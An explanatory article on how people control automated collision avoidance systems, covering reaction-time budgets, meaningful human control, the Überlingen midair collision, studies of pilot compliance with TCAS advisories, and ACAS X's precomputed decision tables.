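# Human control of automated collision avoidance: intervening in real time and reviewing afterwards

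## How a person can control a decision made faster than people react

A collision avoidance system detects that a vehicle is about to hit something, then either tells the person in charge what to do or moves the vehicle out of the way. Airliners, fighter jets, cars and satellites rely on such systems because people are often too slow, too few or too incapacitated to avoid the collision unaided. Air defence weapons are designed to hit their targets, but they operate under similar time pressure. In all these cases, people have handed part of an urgent decision to a machine, which raises the question of what control over that decision they have kept.

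Suppose a driver on a motorway at 100 km/h glances at a phone while the traffic ahead stops. The car's automatic emergency braking calculates from the gap and the closing speed that the driver no longer has time to react, and it applies the brakes without anyone's approval. The driver first notices when the seat belt tightens. People still influenced the decision, because engineers chose how short the gap must get before the software brakes, and a regulator may have limited that choice. If the same car later brakes hard for a shadow, the manufacturer can study the recording and change the software.

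A *human in the loop* must perform or approve an action before it happens. A *human on the loop* watches a machine that acts by itself, and can cancel or replace its action. These terms are vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces them with a causal test of whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would, the person's role is to stop or change decisions rather than to enable them. On Baum and Laux's account, the person therefore has different kinds of role at two adjacent levels of a widely used scale of automation, "acts if the human approves" and "allows the human a limited time to veto", although their placement suggests that the second is only slightly more automatic.

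If a system needs a person's approval before it acts and the person responds too late, it does nothing and the vehicles collide. When the system acts on its own and the person can only override it, a late response leaves the machine's action in place, right or wrong. A designer who expects people to respond slowly will therefore prefer the override, but must then consider the risk of unnecessary emergency stops.

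People can also exert control at different times. *Real-time intervention* is an action, approval or veto that arrives soon enough to change the decision at hand. *Advance control* is the choice of rules, thresholds and operating limits before the machine meets the situation. *Retrospective control* is the review of past decisions by people who have the power to change, restrict or withdraw the system. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct live, although a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance still shapes what it does. They count such choices as human involvement in a running system only if people can revise them while it is in service, in response to how it behaves. They regard a threshold that nobody can revisit as part of the design.

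A person intervenes before an action takes effect and reviews it afterwards, however much time has passed. If a system proposes an action on Monday for Thursday and an engineer cancels it on Wednesday, that is real-time intervention with a long delay. A review of the car's emergency stop is retrospective even ten seconds later, when it can improve the next stop but cannot help the people who were in the car.

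### Whether later review deserves the word "control"

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that people take before or during an event, which would rule out the phrase "retrospective control". It uses "oversight" for measures taken afterwards and for policy and governance at any time, and "supervision" for control and oversight together. The paper separates the two because control aims to prevent a failure, while oversight often detects it, repairs the damage or gives somebody an incentive to do better. Any oversight that does prevent harm must work through some form of control. An organisation that blurs the two can present its audits as evidence that someone could have stopped an accident.

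Control and oversight are hard to separate. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system live and steps in, which amounts to real-time intervention. They discuss a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which could be described as an automated process that somebody oversees or as a single system with a human in the loop. They concede that the choice between the descriptions is partly a management decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary differently in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their definition of "oversight" includes live correction of single outputs, analysis of the system's behaviour over weeks, and enforcement of legal duties, and it explicitly extends to time-critical work such as overseeing autonomous vehicles. So "the system is under human oversight" may mean that somebody is ready to intervene in real time,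 or that somebody reviews the system's behaviour afterwards.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether one considers a single encounter or the life of a fleet. Manheim and Homewood are clearly right about a single encounter, because studying a crash afterwards cannot control it. Over the life of a fleet, though, a review that leads to new braking software does change what the cars do. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, that change is a control measure triggered by an oversight decision. The phrase "retrospective control" is defensible for the whole sequence from review to software change, but not for the review alone.

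Reviewing a system's decisions can easily fail to change how it behaves. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI study assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors' feedback went into the model once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could make up for a missing link between the reviewer and the system's behaviour. The study was small and its setting was far from collision avoidance, but the tutors were in the position of a retrospective controller with little power to change the system.

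Power is also useless to a reviewer who cannot see what went wrong. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one requirement that every kind of oversight shares. They argue that more review can catch a reviewer's slip, but cannot help if reviewers lack the understanding needed to recognise a given type of failure.

### The time budget

Whether a person can intervene in real time is partly a matter of arithmetic. The *time budget* runs from the first usable sign of a hazard to the last moment at which action can still avert it. A person can make the decision only if

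$$T_{\text{available}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{move}} + t_{\text{machine}}$$

where the last term is the time the vehicle takes to respond to the controls. The budget closes before the moment of impact, sometimes well before, because avoiding a collision itself takes time.

Take the car again. At 100 km/h it covers 27.8 metres a second, and suppose it can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

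$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 48 \text{ metres}$$

At full speed the car covers those 48 metres in 1.7 seconds, so braking must start at least 1.7 seconds before the impact would occur. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must notice the danger at least 3.2 seconds before impact, when the stopped car is about 90 metres away. A driver who notices it only 2.5 seconds before impact starts braking with 28 metres left and hits the stopped car at about 65 km/h.

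Between 3.2 and 1.7 seconds, a driver who has not yet noticed the danger can no longer avoid the crash, but a computer still can. The length of this interval equals the driver's reaction time. A system that brakes earlier takes over from drivers who might have braked themselves, while one that brakes later can only make the crash less severe. Reaction time also limits the driver's ability to veto the system. If the system brakes at full force for no good reason, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to realize this and cancel the braking has already lost 43 km/h, which can endanger whoever is driving behind.

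The 1.5-second figure is a convenient approximation, too rough to rely on heavily. *Reaction time* is the interval from detecting a stimulus to starting a response, but measurements on the road often include time the driver chose to wait. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) reports that when a traffic light turned yellow, drivers farther away took longer to brake, probably because they saw no need to hurry. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) says that in studies of real rear-end conflicts, a model in which the driver accumulates evidence as the car ahead grows larger in view describes the start of braking better than a fixed delay does. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) likewise treats brake response time as varying with the gap between the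 cars.

Reaction times depend on the driver and the situation, which is a problem for regulators who want a standard human to compare machines with. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested two driver models from the European approval rules against real near-crashes. One did not behave like the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent, the other seemed overly careful, and neither properly reflected how urgent the situation was. Whatever the exact reaction time, the automated decision is still made faster than a person can react.

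*Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives typical times for a pilot to respond to another aircraft on a collision course. Seeing the object takes 0.1 seconds, recognising it as an aircraft 1.0, becoming aware of the collision course 5.0, and deciding whether to turn left or right 4.0. The pilot's muscles then take 0.4 seconds to react, and the aircraft takes 2.0 to begin to move. The total is 12.5 seconds, of which 9 are spent understanding the danger and deciding what to do. A device that told the pilot which way to go could therefore save most of the time, while faster muscle reactions would save at most 0.4 seconds.

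The time available to react can also shrink because it starts only when the pilot has a *usable* sign of danger. To a pilot on a collision course, the other aircraft looks almost motionless. It stays a speck in the windshield for a long time and then suddenly fills it. An electronic alert gives the pilot a usable sign earlier. The FAA cites accident investigators' findings that a traffic alerting system would have given 30 to 39 seconds of warning before two aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, and more than 20 seconds in most other recent midair collisions. With that much warning, a pilot could have made the decision, provided that enough time remained for the turn itself.

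In automated collision avoidance, the computing cycle takes milliseconds, so sensors and processors can repeat their calculation many times while a person blinks. The hazard itself can take longer to develop, because its pace does not depend on the speed of the computing.

The margin is about a second for a fighter jet diving at the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that F-16 pilots in tests did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and that engineers set the jet's automatic recovery to begin with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. Two converging airliners have tens of seconds. *How TCAS Works*, a briefing slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the first alert at 20 to 48 seconds before the other aircraft arrives and the instruction to manoeuvre (a *resolution advisory*) at 15 to 35 seconds before. Satellite operators may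 know of a close approach days ahead.

### Speed, volume and incapacity

If the satellite operator has days to decide, reaction time can't be the reason a machine makes the decision. People tend to describe three different obstacles as "too fast for humans", and each needs a different remedy.

*Speed* is the failure of the inequality above. Earlier warning helps, and so does an instruction that spares the person the thinking.

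*Volume* means that a person has enough time to make each decision but not enough to make all of them. In a hypothetical case, if a satellite operator received 1,000 alerts a day and a careful analyst needed 20 minutes for each, the work would take 333 hours a day. That would require 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts, without allowing for absences. More staff or better sorting of the alerts would solve this problem, but neither would help a driver who has one second left to react.

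*Incapacity* means that the person who ought to decide cannot. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command recounts how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G (more than eight times his own weight). His instructor knew that he could not wake in time to pull out. Less than four seconds before impact, with the student still doing nothing, the jet rolled itself upright, climbed at 5 G and levelled off. The student did not act because he was unconscious; four seconds might well have been enough for an alert pilot, given how close to the ground the test pilots were willing to go.

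Inattention is a milder and far more common form of incapacity. The rules for driver control assistance systems on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, acknowledge that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. A system that works well can therefore leave the driver too inattentive to serve as its backup.

| System | Time the hazard leaves | Why a person cannot decide unaided |
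|---|---|---|
| TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend | Tens of seconds | Speed, in part: time to act, little time to work out how |
| ACAS X, its successor, which uses rules computed before the flight | Tens of seconds | Speed, in part |
| Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets out of dives | About a second | Speed and incapacity |
| Automatic emergency braking in cars | A few seconds at most | Speed, often with inattention |
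| Automated driving under a driver's supervision | Seconds | Speed and inattention |
| Waymo's driverless cars, which remote staff can advise | Seconds | Speed, for anyone at a distance; volume across the fleet |
| Starlink satellites | Hours to days | Volume |
| Air defence weapons | Seconds to minutes | Speed; volume when many missiles arrive together |

### What would make the control meaningful

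A person can be in the loop and hardly decide anything, as when their whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. Campaigners and diplomats who argued about autonomous weapons adopted the phrase *meaningful human control* for what that person lacks, which is control strong enough that the system responds to human reasons and that others can fairly hold someone responsible for what it does. The phrase caught on before anyone had said precisely what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extended the theory by letting the mechanism include machines.

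Under the *tracking* condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". One example of failure is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A system that gets good results must also get them by responding to the right thing, and would have to keep doing so if the facts were different. For emergency braking, the test is whether the car would brake if a collision were coming and would not brake otherwise. A *false activation*, an intervention when no collision was going to happen (pilots call it a nuisance activation), fails this test, and so does a missed obstacle. No real system passes every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody must set a reasonable threshold.

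Tracking also depends on what people know. A crew who know that a fuel gauge always reads 10 per cent too high can correct for the error, but a new crew who don't know will be misled. A system can also be under human control when it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, rather than those of the person at the controls. This can be true even if the system serves bad ends, such as those of a wicked commander.

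The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the system. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because they had chosen to drink.

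Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to aircraft collision avoidance. A pilot who normally defers to the system in a split-second emergency has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to. If he skipped the check, he can be responsible for a collision because of that omission. If he did all he could and the fault lay in the design or maintenance, responsibility traces to the people who did that work. However, the same person must both know the machine's limits and understand that they will answer for what it does. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the limits but assume the users will answer for the machine, while the users know they will answer for it but don't know its limits.

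Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls when the machine acts. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) treats the point of the concept as describing how people can exert control even when they are not in operational control. One proposal in the weapons literature he surveys lists three ways to secure this control. "Boxed autonomy" confines the system to limits that a person sets in advance, "denied autonomy" leaves every critical event to a human, and "supervised autonomy" has people watching throughout and stepping in when needed. None of the three covers review afterwards, but Calvert allows for it in automated driving, where designers, regulators and society at large can exert control from a distance by updating the system.

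## TCAS: the computer advises and the pilot acts

A pilot on a collision course spends most of the available time working out what is happening and which way to go. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works this out for the pilot. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the version called TCAS II. It instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and in most aircraft the pilot must move the controls to carry out the instruction. The pilot is therefore in the loop, but the rules now leave the pilot very little to decide.

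### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it transmits an interrogation, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before its reply, and the closing speed from how that distance changes. The antenna also measures bearing, but so roughly that TCAS II only instructs pilots to move up or down. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

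The computer then estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the range *r* by the closing speed *c*:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{c}$$

Two airliners nine nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a mile a second, have 36 seconds. The formula breaks down when aircraft converge slowly. A pair flying almost side by side, one mile apart and closing at 30 knots, would appear to have two minutes, yet a modest turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore built in a protective distance *D*:

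$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}$$

For a resolution advisory at airliner cruising altitudes, *D* is 1.1 nautical miles. The correction takes only half a second off the head-on pair's time. The slow pair are already inside *D*, so they count as a threat in range immediately.

The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or on course to be close when they meet. TCAS projects the current climb or descent forward and has no information about where the pilot intends to level off. An airliner climbing fast to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft can therefore set off an alert even when both crews are following their controller's instructions.

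The first alert is a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "traffic, traffic" that prepares the pilots and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the threat persists, a *resolution advisory* follows. The computer models a climb and a descent, picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap (preferably without the aircraft crossing altitudes), and issues the gentlest instruction that gives enough room. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The computer rechecks the instruction every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. It issues no resolution advisories near the ground, which mattered in the 2025 collision over Washington.

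How well TCAS works depends on how the pilot responds. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) explains that the timing of the advisories assumes the pilot begins to manoeuvre after 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For later advisories in the same encounter, the standard model assumes 2.5 seconds and 0.35 g. A level aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, so it reaches that rate about eight seconds after the advisory. It then gains 25 feet a second. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft gains about 460 feet by that point, or 125 feet less if the pilot starts five seconds later than assumed.

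### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. They were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Zurich air traffic control was handling both aircraft, with one controller working alone while a colleague rested. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using the flight recorders, TCAS data and radio recordings.

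| Seconds to collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend; they begin about two seconds later | TCAS instructs the crew to climb; in the same second the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the climb instruction; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
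| 29 | | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster; the aircraft keeps descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The two computers had chosen compatible directions more than half a minute before the collision. If the Tupolev had ignored every instruction and stayed level, a Boeing that followed its first instruction as the standard specifies would have passed about 700 feet below it.

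The Tupolev's captain had to choose between the urgent order the controller had just given him and the TCAS instruction that contradicted it. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knew that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend. The controller also mistakenly told the crew that the Boeing was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was approaching from the left.

The BFU named two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advisory. It also found that the TCAS rules and instructions from international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, which makes the captain's decision easier to understand. The pilots had received TCAS training, but none of the crew had flown full-scenario simulator exercises in training.

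### What the rule leaves to the pilot

The investigators concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to comply with the advisory without delay and then tell the controller what they are doing, according to a passage of their report quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Investigation Report May 2004*. Stopping to check with the controller or with other instruments could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, similarly held that advisories take priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page by the Swiss regulator BAZL, also says that pilots must obey an advisory at once, even when it contradicts air traffic control.

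International guidance lets a pilot depart from an advisory when following it would endanger the aircraft, for example because of terrain, a higher-priority warning or insufficient climb performance. According to Londner and Moss, American crews may also decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear.

The main argument for a strict rule is coordination. TCAS gives each crew an instruction that is safe on the assumption that the other crew will not do the opposite of what TCAS told them. A pilot who improvises therefore also puts the other aircraft at risk, and its crew has no way of knowing. Usually having good judgement does not justify improvising, because the other crew would also have to predict the pilot's decision with half a minute left before a collision.

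The pilot still has to recognise exceptions and fly the manoeuvre accurately. Regulators settled the harder question in advance, which is whether to follow TCAS or the controller when they conflict. This advance control works only if the pilot complies. In June 2011, nine years after Überlingen, the crew of a business jet over Switzerland received a climb advisory but followed a controller's clearance to descend. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the jet passed an Airbus A319 with 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Neither crew saw the other aircraft. Both business jet pilots were experienced managers at their company, and the investigators could not explain their actions.

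### An audit of the pilots

For years nobody knew how often pilots failed to follow resolution advisories (RAs). EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) cites estimates from 1% to 35%, depending on the source and on what counted as not following. The best evidence since then comes from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022; first released in 2020), which examined 12 months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report each RA to the ground, so Michalski and Drozdowski could compare the instruction with what the aircraft then did.

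Drozdowski and Michalski found 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory. They discarded advisories shorter than eight seconds, because these might end before a pilot could respond, and kept 1,176 first advisories. Such encounters are rare for any one pilot. *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA*, an article by the same researchers (2020), puts the rate at one per 6,567 flight hours.

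The original analysis, Method A, followed industry guidance exactly and compared the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed required. Experts objected that a pilot could respond perfectly and still fail this test. Method B therefore tests whether the aircraft changed its vertical speed as much as it could have within those 8 seconds, allowing for a five-second reaction and 0.25 g of acceleration.

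| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The famous figure of 34% flown in the opposite direction is mostly an artefact of the scoring method. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international associations of controllers and pilots, repeated the figure and called the trend alarming. But of the 348 "opposite" responses, 315 were to instructions to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, close to the average in these cases, and its pilot waits five seconds and then pushes over at 0.25 g, it will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute three seconds after starting to push over. Method A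 scores that response as opposite because the aircraft is still climbing, while Method B scores it as following.

In the 2020 article, Drozdowski and Michalski had described these pilots as increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. When they reclassified the responses, they found that almost none of the pilots had done so and most had levelled off late. They acknowledge that Method A may overcount opposite responses, and they want data from the aircraft's own recorders to settle which method is better. At least part of the improvement under Method A from 38% to 55% has the same cause, since twelve seconds give a pilot time to finish the manoeuvre. The 55% also comes from a somewhat different sample, because the shorter advisories drop out.

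Eight seconds after an instruction to climb or descend, which requires a real manoeuvre, only 24% of responses were good enough under Method A and 31% under the more forgiving Method B. Of 22 crews told to climb from level flight, 15 made no measurable response within eight seconds. In 31 cases, TCAS issued a second advisory that strengthened or reversed the first, or otherwise demanded more than a return to level flight. By then the first instruction had stopped working, yet pilots failed to respond correctly in more than half of these cases. However, "followed" is a demanding standard. The crew of the Boeing over Überlingen escaped criticism, but they took about 14 seconds from the advisory to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and their response would probably have been scored as too weak at eight seconds.

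None of this measures how much danger the pilots caused. That would require knowing how close each pair would have come without TCAS, but the radar shows only what happened after one or both crews had reacted. The other aircraft may have moved, or a second advisory may have changed the outcome. Michalski and Drozdowski compared miss distances in the closest encounters. Under Method A, the vertical gap was 643 feet when pilots followed a climb advisory and averaged 331 feet when they responded weakly, but the first figure comes from a single flight. For aircraft told to stop climbing, the supposedly opposite responses ended with the largest gaps. In their summary, they nevertheless say that the miss distances confirm a safety benefit from compliance. Compliance probably does make flights safer, but there is too little data here to confirm it.

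There are few newer figures. Airlines can measure compliance much more precisely from their flight recorders but seldom publish the results. IATA, the airlines' trade association, announced that it would add Method B indicators to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025, which would let participating airlines track their own crews' compliance. BAZL reports that advisories in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022, so compliance matters more, but the increase doesn't show whether compliance has improved.

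The radar study retrospectively reviews how pilots responded to TCAS advisories, and it treats the advisories as correct. Its main recommendation is that airlines monitor their crews, give them feedback and correct them. It does not investigate why pilots departed from the advisories or whether each advisory was worth following.

Reviews of TCAS itself have used similar evidence but led to changes in the software. Before the current version, 7.1, the most common advisory was a spoken "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not make clear which way to adjust. EUROCONTROL describes many cases in which pilots sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it. The designers replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". They also corrected a fault in the reversal logic. The old software would not reverse an advisory if two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other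 vertically, as can happen when one crew follows TCAS and the other follows a controller's instruction to move in the same direction. The new software detects that one aircraft is not complying with its advisory and reverses the other aircraft's advisory, provided at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. Both changes are examples of full retrospective control, because people reviewed past failures and then changed the system.

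### The reasons pilots give

EUROCONTROL also ran a voluntary survey of pilots, summarised in *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017 and drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. The resulting estimate was that pilots did not follow about 11% of advisories. This is far below the radar figures, probably because pilots who responded slowly or gently remember having responded.

The most common reason, at 45% of the cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. In another 15%, pilots reported that the advisory ended before they could act, and in 11% that they were close to the ground. EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of the departures from the advisory potentially legitimate, including cases where the advisory was very short or the aircraft was near terrain. It does not accept visual contact as a valid reason.

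Pilots who trust their eyes over TCAS have a reason, because it often alerts when nothing is wrong. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data which found that 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where pilots expect another aircraft alongside and can often see it, and where climbing means abandoning the landing. If most alarms are false, a pilot who ignores one will usually be safe and will remember that.

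But the pilot cannot tell from one alarm whether it is one of the harmless majority. The aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one on the display, and even if it is, it may turn. Seeing it also does not help the other crew. In November 2011, the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 watched the other aircraft throughout and kept descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew, who had correctly begun to descend, then had to reverse into a climb.

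Visual contact also explains less than the survey suggests. If it were the main reason pilots don't follow advisories, they should comply better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see. But in the European radar data, pilots followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet by the strict measure.

The strongest evidence against leaving the choice to pilots comes from Londner and Moss, who studied 80,955 American encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% of pilots met this lenient test, and only 29% did when the advisory required the aircraft to reverse its climb or descent. Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million dangerous encounters. The collision risk was higher when each simulated pilot's chance of responding depended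 on the situation than when every pilot had the same average chance, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

Londner and Moss point out that even if a descent is safer under a standard model of pilot response, a climb may be the safer instruction if pilots are more likely to fly it. Designers can therefore account for how likely pilots are to disobey each instruction when deciding which one the system should give.

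### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the manoeuvre. Otherwise, the flight director, a guidance display, shows the pilot what to fly. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. EUROCONTROL identified the autopilot connection as the only cockpit measure that could reduce the effect of pilots not following advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes both this connection and a second function, alert prevention, which makes the aircraft approach its assigned level more gradually so that fewer unnecessary advisories occur.

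Estimates of the benefit of automatic responses come from simulation. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study by Europe's air traffic research partnership, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, measured the *risk ratio*. This is the probability of a near mid-air collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) with TCAS divided by the probability without it. With manual flying, and assuming that roughly one pilot in five ignored advisories, the ratio was 32.3%. It fell to 12.5% if every TCAS aircraft had an autopilot that responded after four seconds at 0.25 g and nobody interfered. If half the fleet had these autopilots, the ratio was 22.0%.

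With a seven-second delay, and with the same pilots still ignoring advisories, the coupled fleet did worse than the manual one, at 38.6%. A faster response could also let TCAS alert later, which would spare pilots some false alarms. In a test with advisories issued three seconds later and a two-second response, risk still fell by about 60% from the manual baseline. But in one simulated encounter, the later alert led the computer to choose the wrong direction, and a vertical gap of 1,200 feet shrank to 50 feet.

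Coupling TCAS to the autopilot moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. The aircraft manoeuvres even if the crew is incapacitated or hesitates, and a crew that wants to do something else must override it. The promised benefit depends on how often crews do this. When SESAR Joint Undertaking assumed that pilots who ignore advisories today would still ignore them with the autopilot connected, the risk ratio improved only from 32.3% to 30.9%.

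## ACAS X: avoidance rules computed before the flight

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand, and changing them is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes. The intended successor to TCAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives pilots the same kinds of advisory but chooses between them differently. People decide how bad a collision, an unnecessary alarm or a change of instruction would be, instead of writing rules such as "if the other aircraft is just below, climb". Before any flight, a computer uses those judgments to work out the best advisory for every situation in the engineers' model and stores the answers in a table.

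The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) was an early report to the agency. ACAS X now has versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), helicopters (Xr) and drones (Xu).

### Finding the cheapest advisory

ACAS X treats an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to model a series of decisions with uncertain results. A *state* describes the situation, including where both aircraft are and how fast they are moving. In each state the system can issue one of the advisories or stay silent. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each possible next state, accounting for how aircraft drift and how pilots respond. The process assigns a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, with an extra penalty for reversing or strengthening an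 advisory.

The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would be closest. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ time steps left:

$$J_k(s)=\min_a\left[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{k-1}(s')\right]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. At $k=0$, the cost is the collision cost if the aircraft are in the same place and zero otherwise. The calculation works backward from there, using the costs at each step to find those one step earlier. The advisory with the lowest total cost goes into the table.

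A simplified encounter shows what this produces. Suppose altitude is divided into blocks, and a collision happens if both aircraft are in the same block at the end. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 50. Without an advisory, the aircraft drifts up one block 40% of the time, drifts down one block 40% of the time, and stays in its block 20% of the time. After a "climb" advisory, it moves up one block 90% of the time and stays in its block the other 10%, when the pilot does not respond. "Descend" works the same way in the other direction.

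With one step left and both aircraft level, giving no instruction has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. An instruction to climb has an expected cost of 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150, as does an instruction to descend, so the table entry is either of these. If the aircraft is already one block above the other, climbing rules out a collision and the cost is 50.

With two steps left and the aircraft level, staying silent has a 20% chance of leading to the state with a penalty of 150 and an 80% chance of leading to one with a penalty of 50, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 50 = 70. Climbing immediately has an expected penalty of 50 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 110, so waiting is better.

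| Position relative to the other aircraft | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|
| One block above | Climb (55) | Climb (50) |
| Level | No advisory (70) | Climb or descend (150) |
| One block below | Descend (55) | Descend (50) |

The system alerts when the aircraft are already a block apart but not when they are level. It waits because a level aircraft will probably drift up or down, and the system can then advise the pilot to continue in that direction. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the same pattern appeared in a simplified version of the real calculation and surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

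The answer also depends on the penalty assigned to an advisory, which reflects someone's judgment of how much a pilot should be disturbed. In the toy encounter, waiting is better only if that penalty is more than 10. If the engineers set it at 5, with the same aircraft and physics, the table's entry for a level aircraft is to climb or descend immediately.

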